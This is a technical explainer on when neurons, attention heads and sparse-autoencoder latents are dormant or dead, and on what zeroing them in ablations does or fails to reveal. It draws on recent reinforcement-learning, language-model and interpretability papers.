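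Some networks add the outputs of several branches. If one branch contributes 5 and another contributes −5, the sum is zero and looks inactive, even though both branches are working. If the second branch contributes nothing, the sum is 5 and looks active, which hides the inactive branch.

With nonlinearities other than ReLU, a neuron's activation is also a less reliable sign of whether it can learn. A leaky ReLU neuron with a pre-activation of −3 outputs only −0.03, but its incoming weights still get a gradient.

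Normalisation layers rescale all the neurons in a layer together. One very large activation can shrink the others, so a neuron's normalised activation depends partly on the other neurons in the layer.

Someone planning an ablation can avoid the problem with branches by recording the activation of the part she will edit instead of the sum. The other two problems matter less to her. The activation after normalisation measures how much an ablation removes, because that is what the neuron sends onward.

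Liu and colleagues' replacement, GraMa, has the same form as the dormancy score but uses the size of a neuron's gradient instead of its activation. A neuron counts as inactive if its gradient size, divided by the layer's average, is at or below a threshold. ReGraMa resets these neurons as ReDo does, giving them new incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero.

They compared the two methods on BRO-net, an agent whose network has normalisation layers and residual branches. Its tasks include making a simulated dog or humanoid stand, walk and run. On the dog-walking task, ReDo missed neurons with small gradients and reset many with large ones. The table shows performance relative to BRO-net without resets, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations. It includes Continual Backprop, an older method whose score also depends on a neuron's outgoing weights.

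| Method | Humanoid stand | Humanoid run | Dog stand | Dog walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGraMa | 1.21 ± 0.03 | 1.16 ± 0.08 | 1.12 ± 0.08 | 1.08 ± 0.04 |
| ReDo | 1.17 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.12 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |
| Continual Backprop | 1.18 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.12 | 1.06 ± 0.04 | 1.09 ± 0.07 |

ReGraMa improved on the original agent in all four tasks, while ReDo made it slightly worse in three. Continual Backprop did marginally better than ReGraMa on dog walking, although the paper claims that ReGraMa beat every competing method. Each task had three runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable. ReGraMa's advantage over ReDo depends on the network. In an ordinary ReLU network learning to classify a growing set of image categories, the two methods worked about equally well.

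Liu and colleagues also pruned the neurons that each score labeled inactive in BRO-net. On the dog-walking task, pruning by gradient score reduced performance only slightly, and less than pruning by activation score did. This is evidence that the activation score labels some useful neurons inactive in such a network. But the experiment measured performance over the rest of training, so the loss may partly reflect what those neurons would have learned later, as well as what they contributed when pruned.

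### Which gradient the score uses

A dead ReLU neuron's gradient can be large or zero, depending on whether it is taken with respect to the neuron's activation or its incoming weights. The gradient with respect to the activation is g·u, where g is the gradient of the error at the place the neuron writes to and u is the neuron's outgoing weights. It measures how the error would change if the activation rose slightly, and it can be non-zero even if the neuron never fires. The gradient with respect to the incoming weights is zero whenever the neuron is off, as in the first section's example.

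Suppose g·u is 0.4 on every input. The dead neuron then has a healthy gradient by the first measure, but by the second it gets no gradient and can't learn. The 0.4 means that clamping the neuron to a small positive value such as 0.01 would raise the error by about 0.004. It is irrelevant to zero ablation, which would leave the activation at zero.

The formula for GraMa uses the gradient with respect to the activation. Liu and colleagues give a proof that any dead neuron in a plain ReLU network has a GraMa score of zero. The proof relies on the zero slope of the ReLU, so it applies to the gradients for the pre-activation and the incoming weights, but not to the gradient in the formula. They also say that the gradients GraMa needs are already available after each training update, which fits weight gradients, because training software has to compute and keep those for the update.

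The stored gradients also differ from the formula because they are already averaged over the batch, so positive and negative values can cancel. The formula instead averages the size of the gradient on each input. If a weight's gradient is 0.4 on half the inputs and −0.4 on the other half, the average size is 0.4 but the stored gradient is zero. A neuron that has settled into a useful role can therefore look inactive because its gradients cancel across inputs.

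### Able to learn, or able to affect the output

A small activation does not guarantee a small gradient, or vice versa. In the examples below, the layer's average activation is 1, and the neuron's outgoing weights are u unless stated otherwise.

| Neuron | Activation score | Gradient for the incoming weights | Effect of zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, off on every input | 0 | zero | none |
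| ReLU, pre-activation 0.01 on every input | 0.01 | can be large | removes 0.01u |
| Tanh, pre-activation 6 on every input | about 1 | almost zero | removes about u |
| ReLU that ReDo has just reset, outgoing weights at zero | often near 1 | zero at first | none |
| ReLU, 20 on one input in 1,000, otherwise off | 0.02 | zero except on that input | removes 20u on that input |

The tanh neuron has nearly stopped learning because tanh is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.00002. Zero ablation can still do a lot of damage because later layers may depend on the neuron's constant output. The ReLU neuron at 0.01, by contrast, contributes almost nothing now but may be learning quickly.

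Ablating a neuron that ReDo has just reset cannot change the network's output, even if the neuron activates normally. Ablation may change its activation from 1 to 0, but its outgoing weights are zero, so it sends nothing onward in either case. A researcher could predict this null result by checking those weights, with as much certainty as for a dead neuron.

Engineers need to know which neurons have stopped learning so they can decide which ones to reset. According to *PRIME* (2026), a method called ReSiN resets only neurons that are inactive by both measures. A researcher interpreting an ablation needs to know how much the edit changes what the neuron sends onward, which she can't determine from a low gradient score alone.

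### Recent work, including on language models

Multi-agent reinforcement learning provides further evidence that a neuron's output does not always indicate its ability to learn. In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents in which a "mixing network" combines the agents' individual value estimates into one estimate for the team. They divide the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights by the size of those weights, average this over time, and call the neuron stagnant if the result is below 0.25 of the layer's average. Stagnant neurons occurred mainly in the mixing network, and their number changed differently over time from the numbers of dormant neurons and of neurons classed as inactive under GraMa.

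In a small matrix game, the researchers created stagnant neurons by altering the gradients without changing the network's forward computation. The more stagnant neurons the network had, the larger the error in what it learned. Altering the gradients had no immediate effect on the output, so an ablation just before the change would have given the same result as one just after.

Their method for reviving neurons preserves the output in more cases than ReDo does. It keeps a frozen copy of the old neuron and adds a new trainable neuron alongside it. It then adds a frozen copy of the new neuron with the signs of its outgoing weights reversed. If the old neuron sends a·u and the new one sends b·v, the total is

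a·u + b·v − b·v = a·u

This holds for every input, not just those in a batch on which the old neuron was inactive. The new neuron's outgoing weights aren't zero, so its incoming weights can also start learning immediately.

In single-agent work, *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that dormancy rose and gradients collapsed late in training in large, fully connected networks. Equally large networks with many connections missing largely avoided both problems. Sokar and colleagues found that wider layers had about the same percentage of dormant neurons. Together, these results suggest that adding neurons isn't enough to prevent dormancy, but the pattern of connections may help.

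Evidence from language models is more limited and relies on different definitions of dormancy. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) tracked dormant neurons while fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B with heavy reuse of the same data. The number of dormant neurons rose quickly under standard training, and periodically resetting the model countered the increase. The paper counts a neuron as dormant if its activation varies much less from token to token than is average for its layer. A neuron stuck at a constant 3, like the unit in the first section, would count as dormant even though setting it to zero could have an effect. The paper's counts therefore don't indicate how many neurons a researcher could set to zero without changing the output.

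*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) examined language models that become hard to improve with reinforcement learning after too much supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). These models had large gradients, but the gradients didn't produce useful weight changes or much better performance. The paper's remedy includes resetting neurons that contribute strongly to abnormal outputs, rather than silent neurons. A network can therefore have trouble learning even if its neurons are active and its gradients are large.

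*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed about 5–30% of a language model's weights, and calls the rest "effectively inert". These weights are inert only in the sense that fine-tuning barely changes them. The model still uses them to process every token, and setting them to zero could destroy abilities it learned before fine-tuning.

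## Attention heads that add almost nothing

The neurons in the previous sections output almost nothing because a nonlinearity maps their pre-activation to zero or close to it. An attention head has no such step. It takes a weighted average of value vectors from the current and earlier tokens. Softmax keeps every weight above zero and makes the weights add up to one, so a head can't switch off by giving all tokens zero weight. Heads are therefore almost never dead, though they can be dormant.

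### How a head idles

A head outputs almost nothing if nearly all its attention weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero. In many language models, this is the first token of the text. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives a large share of the attention despite having little meaning.

Suppose a head is processing the last of four tokens. Real value vectors are much longer, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic:

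| Token | Value vector | Weight when the head idles | Weight when it attends to the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.02, −0.01) | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Third | (−1, 2) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | (2, −4) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Output** | | (0.06, −0.02) | (2.92, 0.95) |

Zeroing the head removes hardly anything when it is idle, but when it attends to the second token, zeroing it removes a large vector, about fifty times as long.

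A strong sink can produce a near-zero output only if the sink's value vector is small, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved. Suppose a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on the sink, and its output has length at most δ. The other tokens share a weight of at most ε, so they add a vector no longer than εV, where V is the length of the longest value vector. The sink's own contribution can't be longer than δ + εV, or the other tokens couldn't cancel enough of it. Dividing by the sink's weight gives

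|v_sink| ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

In the example, ε is 0.03, δ is about 0.063 and V is about 4.5, so the sink's value vector can be at most 0.20 long. Its actual length is 0.022. If the sink had only half the weight, the limit would be about 4.6, which would exclude nothing because every value vector in the example is shorter than that. A head without a strong sink can still output zero if its value vectors cancel, for instance with half its weight on (2, 1) and half on (−2, −1).

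In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied why attention sinks form by training a one-layer, single-head transformer to predict the next character in artificial sequences. Usually the next character depended only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters, however, it was a copy of the character before the trigger.

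The feed-forward block learned the probabilities and the head learned to copy. At trigger characters, the head attended to the character it had to copy. At most other characters, it attended to the start marker, which had the shortest value vector. Zeroing the head's output did not affect ordinary prediction, but it made copying at trigger characters worse than random guessing.

Guo and colleagues attribute the sink to two changes that reinforce each other. Where the rest of the model already predicts well, anything the head adds makes the prediction worse, so training moves the head's attention toward the token that adds least. That token then affects predictions at many positions, so training shrinks its value vector further, which leads the head to attend to it even more. The first token tends to take this role because every later token can attend to it. When the researchers replaced softmax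 with a ReLU, the attention weights no longer had to add up to one, and neither the sink nor the small value vector appeared.

On this account, a dormant head outputs almost nothing at a position because a larger output there would do harm. Zeroing the head can't show this, because it only removes an output that was already near zero.

Sink tokens also tend to have the massive activations described in the first section. In a deeper version of the toy model, removing the first layer eliminated the start marker's unusually large vector and the sink in the next layer. Losing the sink may partly explain why zeroing massive activations ruins LLaMA2-7B, because previously idle heads would begin adding ordinary value vectors to the residual stream. The evidence for this comes from a very small model.

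### A head that works on code and idles on prose

Guo and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in Llama-2-7B. Their clearest example is head 25 in layer 16, counting from zero. They gave the model Wikipedia text and GitHub code, both from a public training dataset called RedPajama. The head put most of its attention on sink tokens in the Wikipedia samples but attended to other tokens in the GitHub samples.

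They also set the head's value vectors to zero and measured the change in the model's loss on each source. The loss rose significantly on GitHub sequences but hardly changed on Wikipedia sequences. The paper plots these changes without giving exact figures.

Removing this head barely affects the model's performance on Wikipedia text. A researcher could predict this result because the head's output is already small on those sequences. But she would be wrong to conclude from Wikipedia alone that the model doesn't use the head.

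Averaging over a mixed test set can also hide a head's effect. Suppose zeroing a head raises the loss by 0.2 on code but not on prose. If 5% of the tokens are code, the average loss rises by only 0.01, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

In the same layer, head 28 is more dormant on GitHub and more active on Wikipedia. Head 20 is also dormant on some inputs and active on others, but the researchers saw no difference between the two sources, so comparing prose with code would not reveal what determines when it is active. Guo and colleagues say that many heads depend on context and that they chose head 25 because its condition is easy to interpret. These three examples show that context-dependent heads exist in Llama-2-7B, but not how common they are.

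### Why attention maps mislead

An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to every other token but not the value vectors, so an idle head and a head that adds a large vector can have the same map. If the first token in the four-token example had the value vector (2, 1) instead of (0.02, −0.01), the weights would be the same, but the head would output about (1.98, 0.96).

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, an image model. What they call no-op sinks were mostly in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In broadcast sinks, which were mostly in deeper layers, the value vector had an ordinary length, and the head added nearly the same vector at every position.

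Editing no-op and broadcast sinks had different effects on the model's final representation of the image. Zeroing a no-op sink's value vector had little effect, but giving the sink an ordinary value vector or removing the attention to it disrupted the representation. The model therefore depended on these heads adding almost nothing, which zeroing the value vector alone would not have shown. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution changed the representation.

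The same distinction matters in language models, but there, later tokens cannot affect the value vector of a sink on the first token. If every prompt begins with the same start marker, the marker's value vector is the same for every prompt. In an image model like DINOv2-G, any position can attend to any other, so a sink can collect information from the whole image.

A head that always puts nearly all its weight on that marker writes nearly the same vector every time. The head is dormant if that vector is small. With a large vector, it is like the unit in the first section that is always at 3, and a researcher needs both zero and mean ablation to recognise it. A sink later in the text, such as the first full stop, can carry information about the words before it, so its value vector can differ between prompts.

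| Where the head's weight goes | Does the attention map show a sink? | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed first token with a tiny value vector | Yes | removes almost nothing | almost no change |
| A fixed first token with an ordinary value vector | Yes | removes a constant vector | almost no change |
| A later token with an ordinary value vector | Yes | removes a vector that can vary | replaces it with an average |
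| Many tokens with tiny value vectors | No | removes almost nothing | almost no change |

The last row shows the opposite mistake. A head can look busy because it attends to many different tokens, and still write almost nothing.

### Twelve ways to score a head

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) compares 12 scores for finding inactive heads. Six are basic scores, and the other six divide each of these by its average for the heads in the same layer. Two of the basic scores use attention weights, measuring either the average weight on the first token or how narrowly each token's attention is concentrated. Two use the lengths of value vectors, either the first token's or the average over all tokens. The last two use the length of the head's output, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.

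The researchers tested the scores on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and history. As a model processed each question, they scored its heads and zeroed those that passed a threshold, so the zeroed heads could differ from one question to the next. They looked for the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the unedited model's.

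Averaged over the 14 models, that share was 4.61% when they chose heads by first-token attention. It was 12.18% when they used the best of the other 11 scores for each model. The most reliable score was the head's average output length relative to its layer. It was the best score for eight models and among the top three for 13. The table shows six of those eight models:

| Model | Heads zeroed using first-token attention | Heads zeroed using relative output length |
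|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo-2 7B, fine-tuned on example answers | 1.70% | 18.95% |
| OLMo-2 7B, then trained on preferences | 2.14% | 20.60% |
| OLMo-2 7B, final instruction-tuned version | 1.46% | 19.54% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, 17.11% is about 175 of the model's 1,024 heads.

First-token attention does especially badly on OLMo-2, partly because these models tend to use additional sink tokens and the score counts only the first token. The score also misses the sink in Qwen2.5 7B, which tends to be the second token.

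The threshold for first-token attention also depends heavily on the dataset. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues calculated the thresholds that would select 15% of the heads in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model on MMLU and two commonsense benchmarks:

| Dataset | Select heads with first-token attention above | Select heads with relative output length below |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.077 | 0.457 |
| PIQA | 0.265 | 0.435 |
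| WinoGrande | 0.109 | 0.473 |

A head that gives the first token just 8% of its attention would count as inactive on MMLU, although so little attention hardly makes that token a sink. The distribution of selected heads across layers also varied by benchmark. On MMLU they were mostly in later layers and made up over 60% of layer 23, while on PIQA they made up more than half of layer 3. When heads were selected by relative output length, both the threshold and the share selected in each layer were more stable.

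Prompt length may explain part of the difference in first-token attention. MMLU prompts in this study included five worked examples and ran to about 3,000 tokens, so heads had many other tokens to attend to. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small fraction of heads gave the first token over 80% of their attention on educational web pages of varying length, but essentially none did on MMLU.

The scores also differ in which heads they classify as inactive. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers set every threshold to select about 10% of heads. Each of the other scores, excluding the layer-relative version of first-token attention, shared at most 19% of its selected heads with first-token attention. A list of "sink heads" is therefore a poor substitute for a list of heads with small outputs.

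### What the threshold allows

In this study, an OLMo-2 head could count as "inactive" even if its output was almost half as long as its layer's average, because the relative output thresholds were between 0.435 and 0.473. Zeroing many such heads can change the model's internal state considerably. The small drop in accuracy is evidence that the model can answer the questions without those heads' contributions, not that the contributions are absent.

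The accuracy criterion is also looser than "no effect". If 1% means one percentage point, a model can answer 140 fewer MMLU questions correctly and still pass. Even more answers could change, because gains and losses cancel. If zeroing the heads turned 700 right answers wrong and 600 wrong answers right, accuracy would fall by 0.7 points. If zeroing them could not change the output, all 14,042 answers would stay the same, as would the probability the model assigns to each option.

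The average of 12.18% is also inflated because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues picked the best of 11 scores for each model on the same questions they used to evaluate it. First-token attention had no such advantage because it is a single score. In Qwen2.5 3B, for example, they could zero 8.78% of heads using the best score but only 7.29% using relative output length. This selection is unlikely to explain the large gaps for OLMo-2, where relative output length was the best score for all four versions. On other datasets, relative output length was the best score for fewer models, seven on WinoGrande and five on PIQA.

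Using such a score to interpret an ablation raises another problem. Suppose a researcher tries several scores and keeps the one whose selected heads can be zeroed with the least harm. If she then zeroes those heads on the same test, the lack of harm is not new evidence about them, because she chose them for that result. It also can't show whether the heads were idle or merely expendable. To separate the two, she would need to define dormancy by a recorded output size, fix the cut-off in advance, and run the ablation on questions she hadn't used to choose the heads. The output thresholds were similar on three datasets, which suggests that a fixed cut-off could work, at least for OLMo-2.

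Like the dormancy score for reinforcement learning agents, a head's output length averaged over positions can be small even when the head writes a lot at a few positions. The copying head in Guo and colleagues' toy model, for example, is idle for stretches between occasional strong outputs.

Output length can also mislead if it is measured before multiplying by the head's output matrix, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did. If one head's matrix shrinks its average tenfold and another's triples it, two heads with equal scores write amounts that differ by a factor of thirty. Guo and colleagues measure value vectors after the output matrix for this reason.

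Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated their test on three models, this time measuring the length after the matrix. The share of heads they could zero fell from 10.97% to 9.88% in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.29% to 5.95% in Qwen2.5 3B, but rose from 7.54% to 9.04% in Qwen2.5 7B. The average changed only from 8.60% to 8.29%, so the choice of measure seems to matter little for the overall count, though the two measures may select different heads. For a particular head, the length after the matrix is the better guide, because zeroing the head removes the vector that the matrix produces.

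The earlier measurement was preferred because the layer sums its heads' contributions before they reach the residual stream, and two contributions can cancel. However, zeroing only one of those two heads would still leave the other's contribution behind.

### Removing the same heads for good

The set of zeroed heads changed with every question, so the average of 12.18% doesn't mean that an engineer could delete an eighth of a model's heads. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) permanently zeroed a fixed set of heads, choosing those with the highest average attention to the first token on MMLU and leaving the first and last layers unchanged.

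Researchers first zeroed one head at a time in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Removing a head with high first-token attention left MMLU accuracy close to the original. Removing a head with low first-token attention had more variable effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the early layers of Gemma and Qwen, however, the effects were small even though first-token attention was low. Removing a single head therefore often has little effect, whether or not it attends strongly to the first token. In some early layers of Llama, by contrast, removing a head lowered accuracy even though first-token attention was high.

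Removing many heads together did more damage, and how much depended on the test. One of the tests, GSM8K, is a set of arithmetic word problems that the model solves by writing out its steps.

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity on WikiText | Average of eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K with 12.5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 10.21 → 11.27 | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% |
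| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 17.31 → 19.87 | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 10.18 → 13.61 | 71.6% → 69.4% | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 7.71 → 20.55 | 67.3% → 63.1% | 49.1% → 44.5% |

In Qwen3 4B, the multiple-choice average fell by 0.6 points and MMLU accuracy by 1.1, while GSM8K accuracy fell by 54 points. Someone who tested only on multiple-choice questions would have concluded that these heads hardly mattered.

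One reason for the difference may be that errors accumulate when a model writes a long answer, whereas a multiple-choice test uses the model's probabilities at a single position. If an edit adds a 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a 200-token answer has a 0.995²⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of avoiding one. That would be enough to explain the fall in Qwen's GSM8K score, although Sok and colleagues didn't measure error rates per token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested only single forward passes, and they note that a wrongly zeroed head has more chances to spoil the result when the model generates text.

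Sink heads may still be better candidates for removal than other heads. Sok and colleagues compared removing them with two other methods, one that ranks components by weight size and one that also uses activations. Removing sink heads preserved the multiple-choice average and GSM8K accuracy best in every model. But in Llama 3.1 8B, removing 25% by the activation-based method raised perplexity only to 10.75, about half the level after removing sink heads. High first-token attention therefore does not reliably identify the heads that contribute least to predicting text.

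Sok and colleagues suggest that sink heads contribute to the residual stream in a "near-invariant way". If so, some of the damage could come from removing a constant that later layers depend on. The researchers could have tested this by replacing each head's output with its mean, but they zeroed the heads without any compensation.

Some evidence suggests that the constant part is small. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing the first token's value vector barely reduces the performance of a model with ordinary attention. That edit removes what heads write by attending to the first token but leaves the rest of their output. If the same holds for the models that Sok and colleagues pruned, most of the damage came from losing what the heads wrote with their remaining attention, or at positions where they weren't attending to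 the first token. A head's average attention to the first token can be high even if the head sometimes does something useful.

Fu and colleagues overstate the results of both pruning studies when they cite them as showing that zeroing over 25% of heads preserves accuracy because those heads "contribute minimally to any task". Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed an average of 12.18% of heads on MMLU, and the heads differed each time. When Sok and colleagues removed a fixed 25% of heads from Llama 3.1 8B, its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.4%.

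### Gates and sink parameters in recent models

Some recent models give heads another way to produce a small output. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, each head has a learned number, called a sink parameter, in the denominator of the softmax:

weight on token i = exp(scoreᵢ) / (Σ exp(scoreⱼ) + exp(sink))

The weights on actual tokens now add up to less than one. If a head has four tokens with scores of 0 and a sink parameter of 5, the four weights add up to about 0.026. The remaining 0.974 goes to the sink, which has no value vector, so it adds exactly zero to the output. The head's output can therefore be close to zero without any token needing a small value vector.

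Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, uses a gate instead. At each position, the model computes a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector and applies a sigmoid function, which gives a number between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the head's output by this number. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as using the same design.

They also show that an ordinary attention sink works much like a gate. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

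(1 − weight on the sink) × (weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors)

In the four-token example, the sink has a weight of 0.97, so the head's output is about 0.03 times the average of the other three value vectors. In GPT-OSS, the formula is exact because the sink parameter adds nothing to the output.

The newer designs still have idle heads. Fu and colleagues averaged the gate, or its equivalent, over many tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. All three had some heads with consistently high values and many with very low ones. Fu and colleagues also trained smaller models with each design, and the differences between heads grew during training and then levelled off. Adding a penalty that evened out the use of heads improved the models' performance, which suggests that idle heads are partly wasted capacity. But the penalty affected how every head was trained,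 so the improvement may not have come from the formerly idle ones.

The main change for someone planning an ablation is that they can no longer use the attention map to spot heads that add almost nothing. A head in Qwen3-Next can put nearly all its attention on a relevant word while its gate is almost closed. Scores based on first-token attention also stop being useful. Sok and colleagues point out that, in a model with an explicit outlet for unneeded attention, their score could be low for every head and therefore useless for ranking them.

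The gate value alone doesn't show how much a head writes either. A head with a gate of 0.1 can write more than one with a gate of 0.9 if the value vectors it averages are much larger. Averaging the gate over tokens also hides heads whose gates rarely open. Measuring the length of the gated output after the output matrix, at each position, avoids these problems in all three designs.

When a head has a gate, the effect of an edit depends on whether a researcher makes it before or after the gate. Suppose she replaces the head's output with its output from another prompt. If the gate is at 0.01 and she makes the replacement before it, only 1% of the difference gets through, and she may see no effect even if the two outputs are very different. If she makes the replacement after the gate, the full difference reaches the output matrix.

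Fesser and colleagues found that adding gates to image models eliminated the no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks. If language models behave the same way, a sink in a gated model is more likely to be adding something than a sink in an ungated one.

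## Sparse-autoencoder latents that never activate

Neurons and attention heads are parts of the model under study, but a sparse autoencoder is a separate network, and the model runs without it. A latent may therefore never activate because of how the autoencoder was trained, rather than because of anything in the model. Zeroing such a latent has no effect, but adding the latent's direction to the model's activations can still change the output a great deal.

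### From a vector to latents and back

Let x be a vector from inside the model, usually the residual stream at one token. For each latent i, the encoder computes a pre-activation and an activation:

zᵢ = wᵢ·(x − b) + βᵢ

aᵢ = f(zᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = b + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here wᵢ and βᵢ are the latent's encoder weights and bias, and b is a vector that all the latents share. The decoder direction uᵢ plays the same role as a neuron's outgoing weights. The autoencoder is trained to bring x̂ close to x while keeping most activations at zero. Designs differ mainly in the function f that produces the zeros.

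The oldest choice is ReLU, with a penalty during training on the total activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK instead, which keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold and sets the activation to zero unless the pre-activation exceeds it. With four latents, k = 2, and JumpReLU thresholds of 1, 4, 1 and 1, the three rules give:

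| Latent | Pre-activation | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways a latent can die, which latents D and C illustrate. If D's pre-activation is negative on every input, ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all silence it. If C's pre-activation is always positive but two other latents always have larger ones, TopK silences it but ReLU does not. JumpReLU can similarly silence a latent whose pre-activation always stays below that latent's own threshold.

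Like a dead ReLU neuron, a latent that never activates gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so its encoder weights and decoder direction don't change. If it has been dead since initialization, it still has its initial random direction.

### Dead before training starts

Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings on different models. Almost no latents were dead in the autoencoder for GPT-2, while 72% were dead in the one for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They found that most of the latents were already dead before the first training step, although they had first suspected that something in AlphaFold3's activations was spoiling the gradients.

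Their explanation starts from the average of x over all inputs, μ. At the start of training the biases are zero, so each pre-activation splits into two parts:

zᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The mean of the input vectors x contributes the same amount to a latent's pre-activation on every input. Suppose one entry of x is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that entry gets about +10 from it every time and always fires, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

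The severity of the problem depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the length of σ, where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry of x. The share of latents that never rise above zero follows in three steps:

1. The encoder weights start as random vectors of length 1. Across latents, the constant part then follows a bell curve with standard deviation |μ|/√d, where d is the number of entries in x.
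2. Across inputs, the varying part has a standard deviation of about |σ|/√d. Among N inputs, its largest value is about C standard deviations, where C is the point that a bell curve exceeds with probability 1/N. For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26.
3. A latent is therefore dead if its constant part is below −C·|σ|/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation from the first step cancels √d and leaves

share dead = Φ(−C/γ)

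Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which also appears in GELU. With γ = 8, C/γ is about 0.53, and Φ(−0.53) is about 30%. Checking a million inputs instead of 100,000 would raise C to 4.75 and lower the share of latents that never activate only to about 28%. Most of these latents have pre-activations so far below zero that more data would not show them activating.

Latents are harder to activate under TopK, because a latent's pre-activation must exceed nearly all the others on at least one input. Simon and colleagues approximate the share of latents that never activate as Φ(t − C/γ), where t depends on the fraction of latents active at once and equals 2.42 for 64 out of 8,192.

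| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 91% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

When γ is very large, the same 64 latents win on every input and the other 8,128 are dead.

The researchers compared γ with the share of dead latents in untrained autoencoders across 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the layers had the same order on both measures, was 0.82 for latents stuck below zero and 0.89 for latents that never made the top k. They rescaled every input to a standard length before measuring γ. Without that step, the correlation within one image model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61, because its worst layers also had the most uneven vector lengths.

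The formula tends to predict too many dead latents when activations have heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than in a normal distribution. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the varying part typically reached 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so some latents fired that the formula had predicted would be dead. In AlphaFold3, where γ was near 15, 98% of latents were dead at the start, in line with the table. In ESM3, 83% were dead, while the table gives 97% for a γ of about 8, the value in its middle layer.

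### Reviving latents

Training can revive some of these latents, but the two kinds recover differently. In artificial data with γ = 20, latents that had never made the top k began to do so within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of the latents already there shrank. Latents stuck below zero recovered only after the shared vector b moved toward μ and canceled the constant part. When the researchers froze b, none of those latents recovered. With γ at 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. In the three real models they checked, b had moved less than 0.3% of the way to μ after 100,000 steps.

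Mean-centering avoids the wait by starting b at the average activation, which removes the constant part. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, but almost none were dead with mean-centering. The extra live latents were also useful. Of 187 known biological concepts, a centered autoencoder with 2,048 latents captured 100, while an uncentered one with 8,192 captured 73. The larger autoencoder's latents evidently did not die for lack of things to represent.

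Among the middle layers tested, mean-centering failed only on Evo1, a genome model, where 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Nearly all the variation in Evo1's activations lies along 4 of 4,096 directions, so the latents that happen to align with those four are always the ones that activate. Rescaling the data so that all directions vary equally left no dead latents. A learning rate or sparsity penalty that is too large can also kill latents later, regardless of the starting point.

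An older remedy is the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used. It trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct x − x̂, the part of the input that the live latents missed. Simon and colleagues found that this loss cannot train latents whose pre-activations are negative, because it applies a ReLU first. It helps mainly by keeping other latents' pre-activations from becoming negative as the activations of the selected latents shrink. In the ESM3 layer, it reduced the share of dead latents to about 25%.

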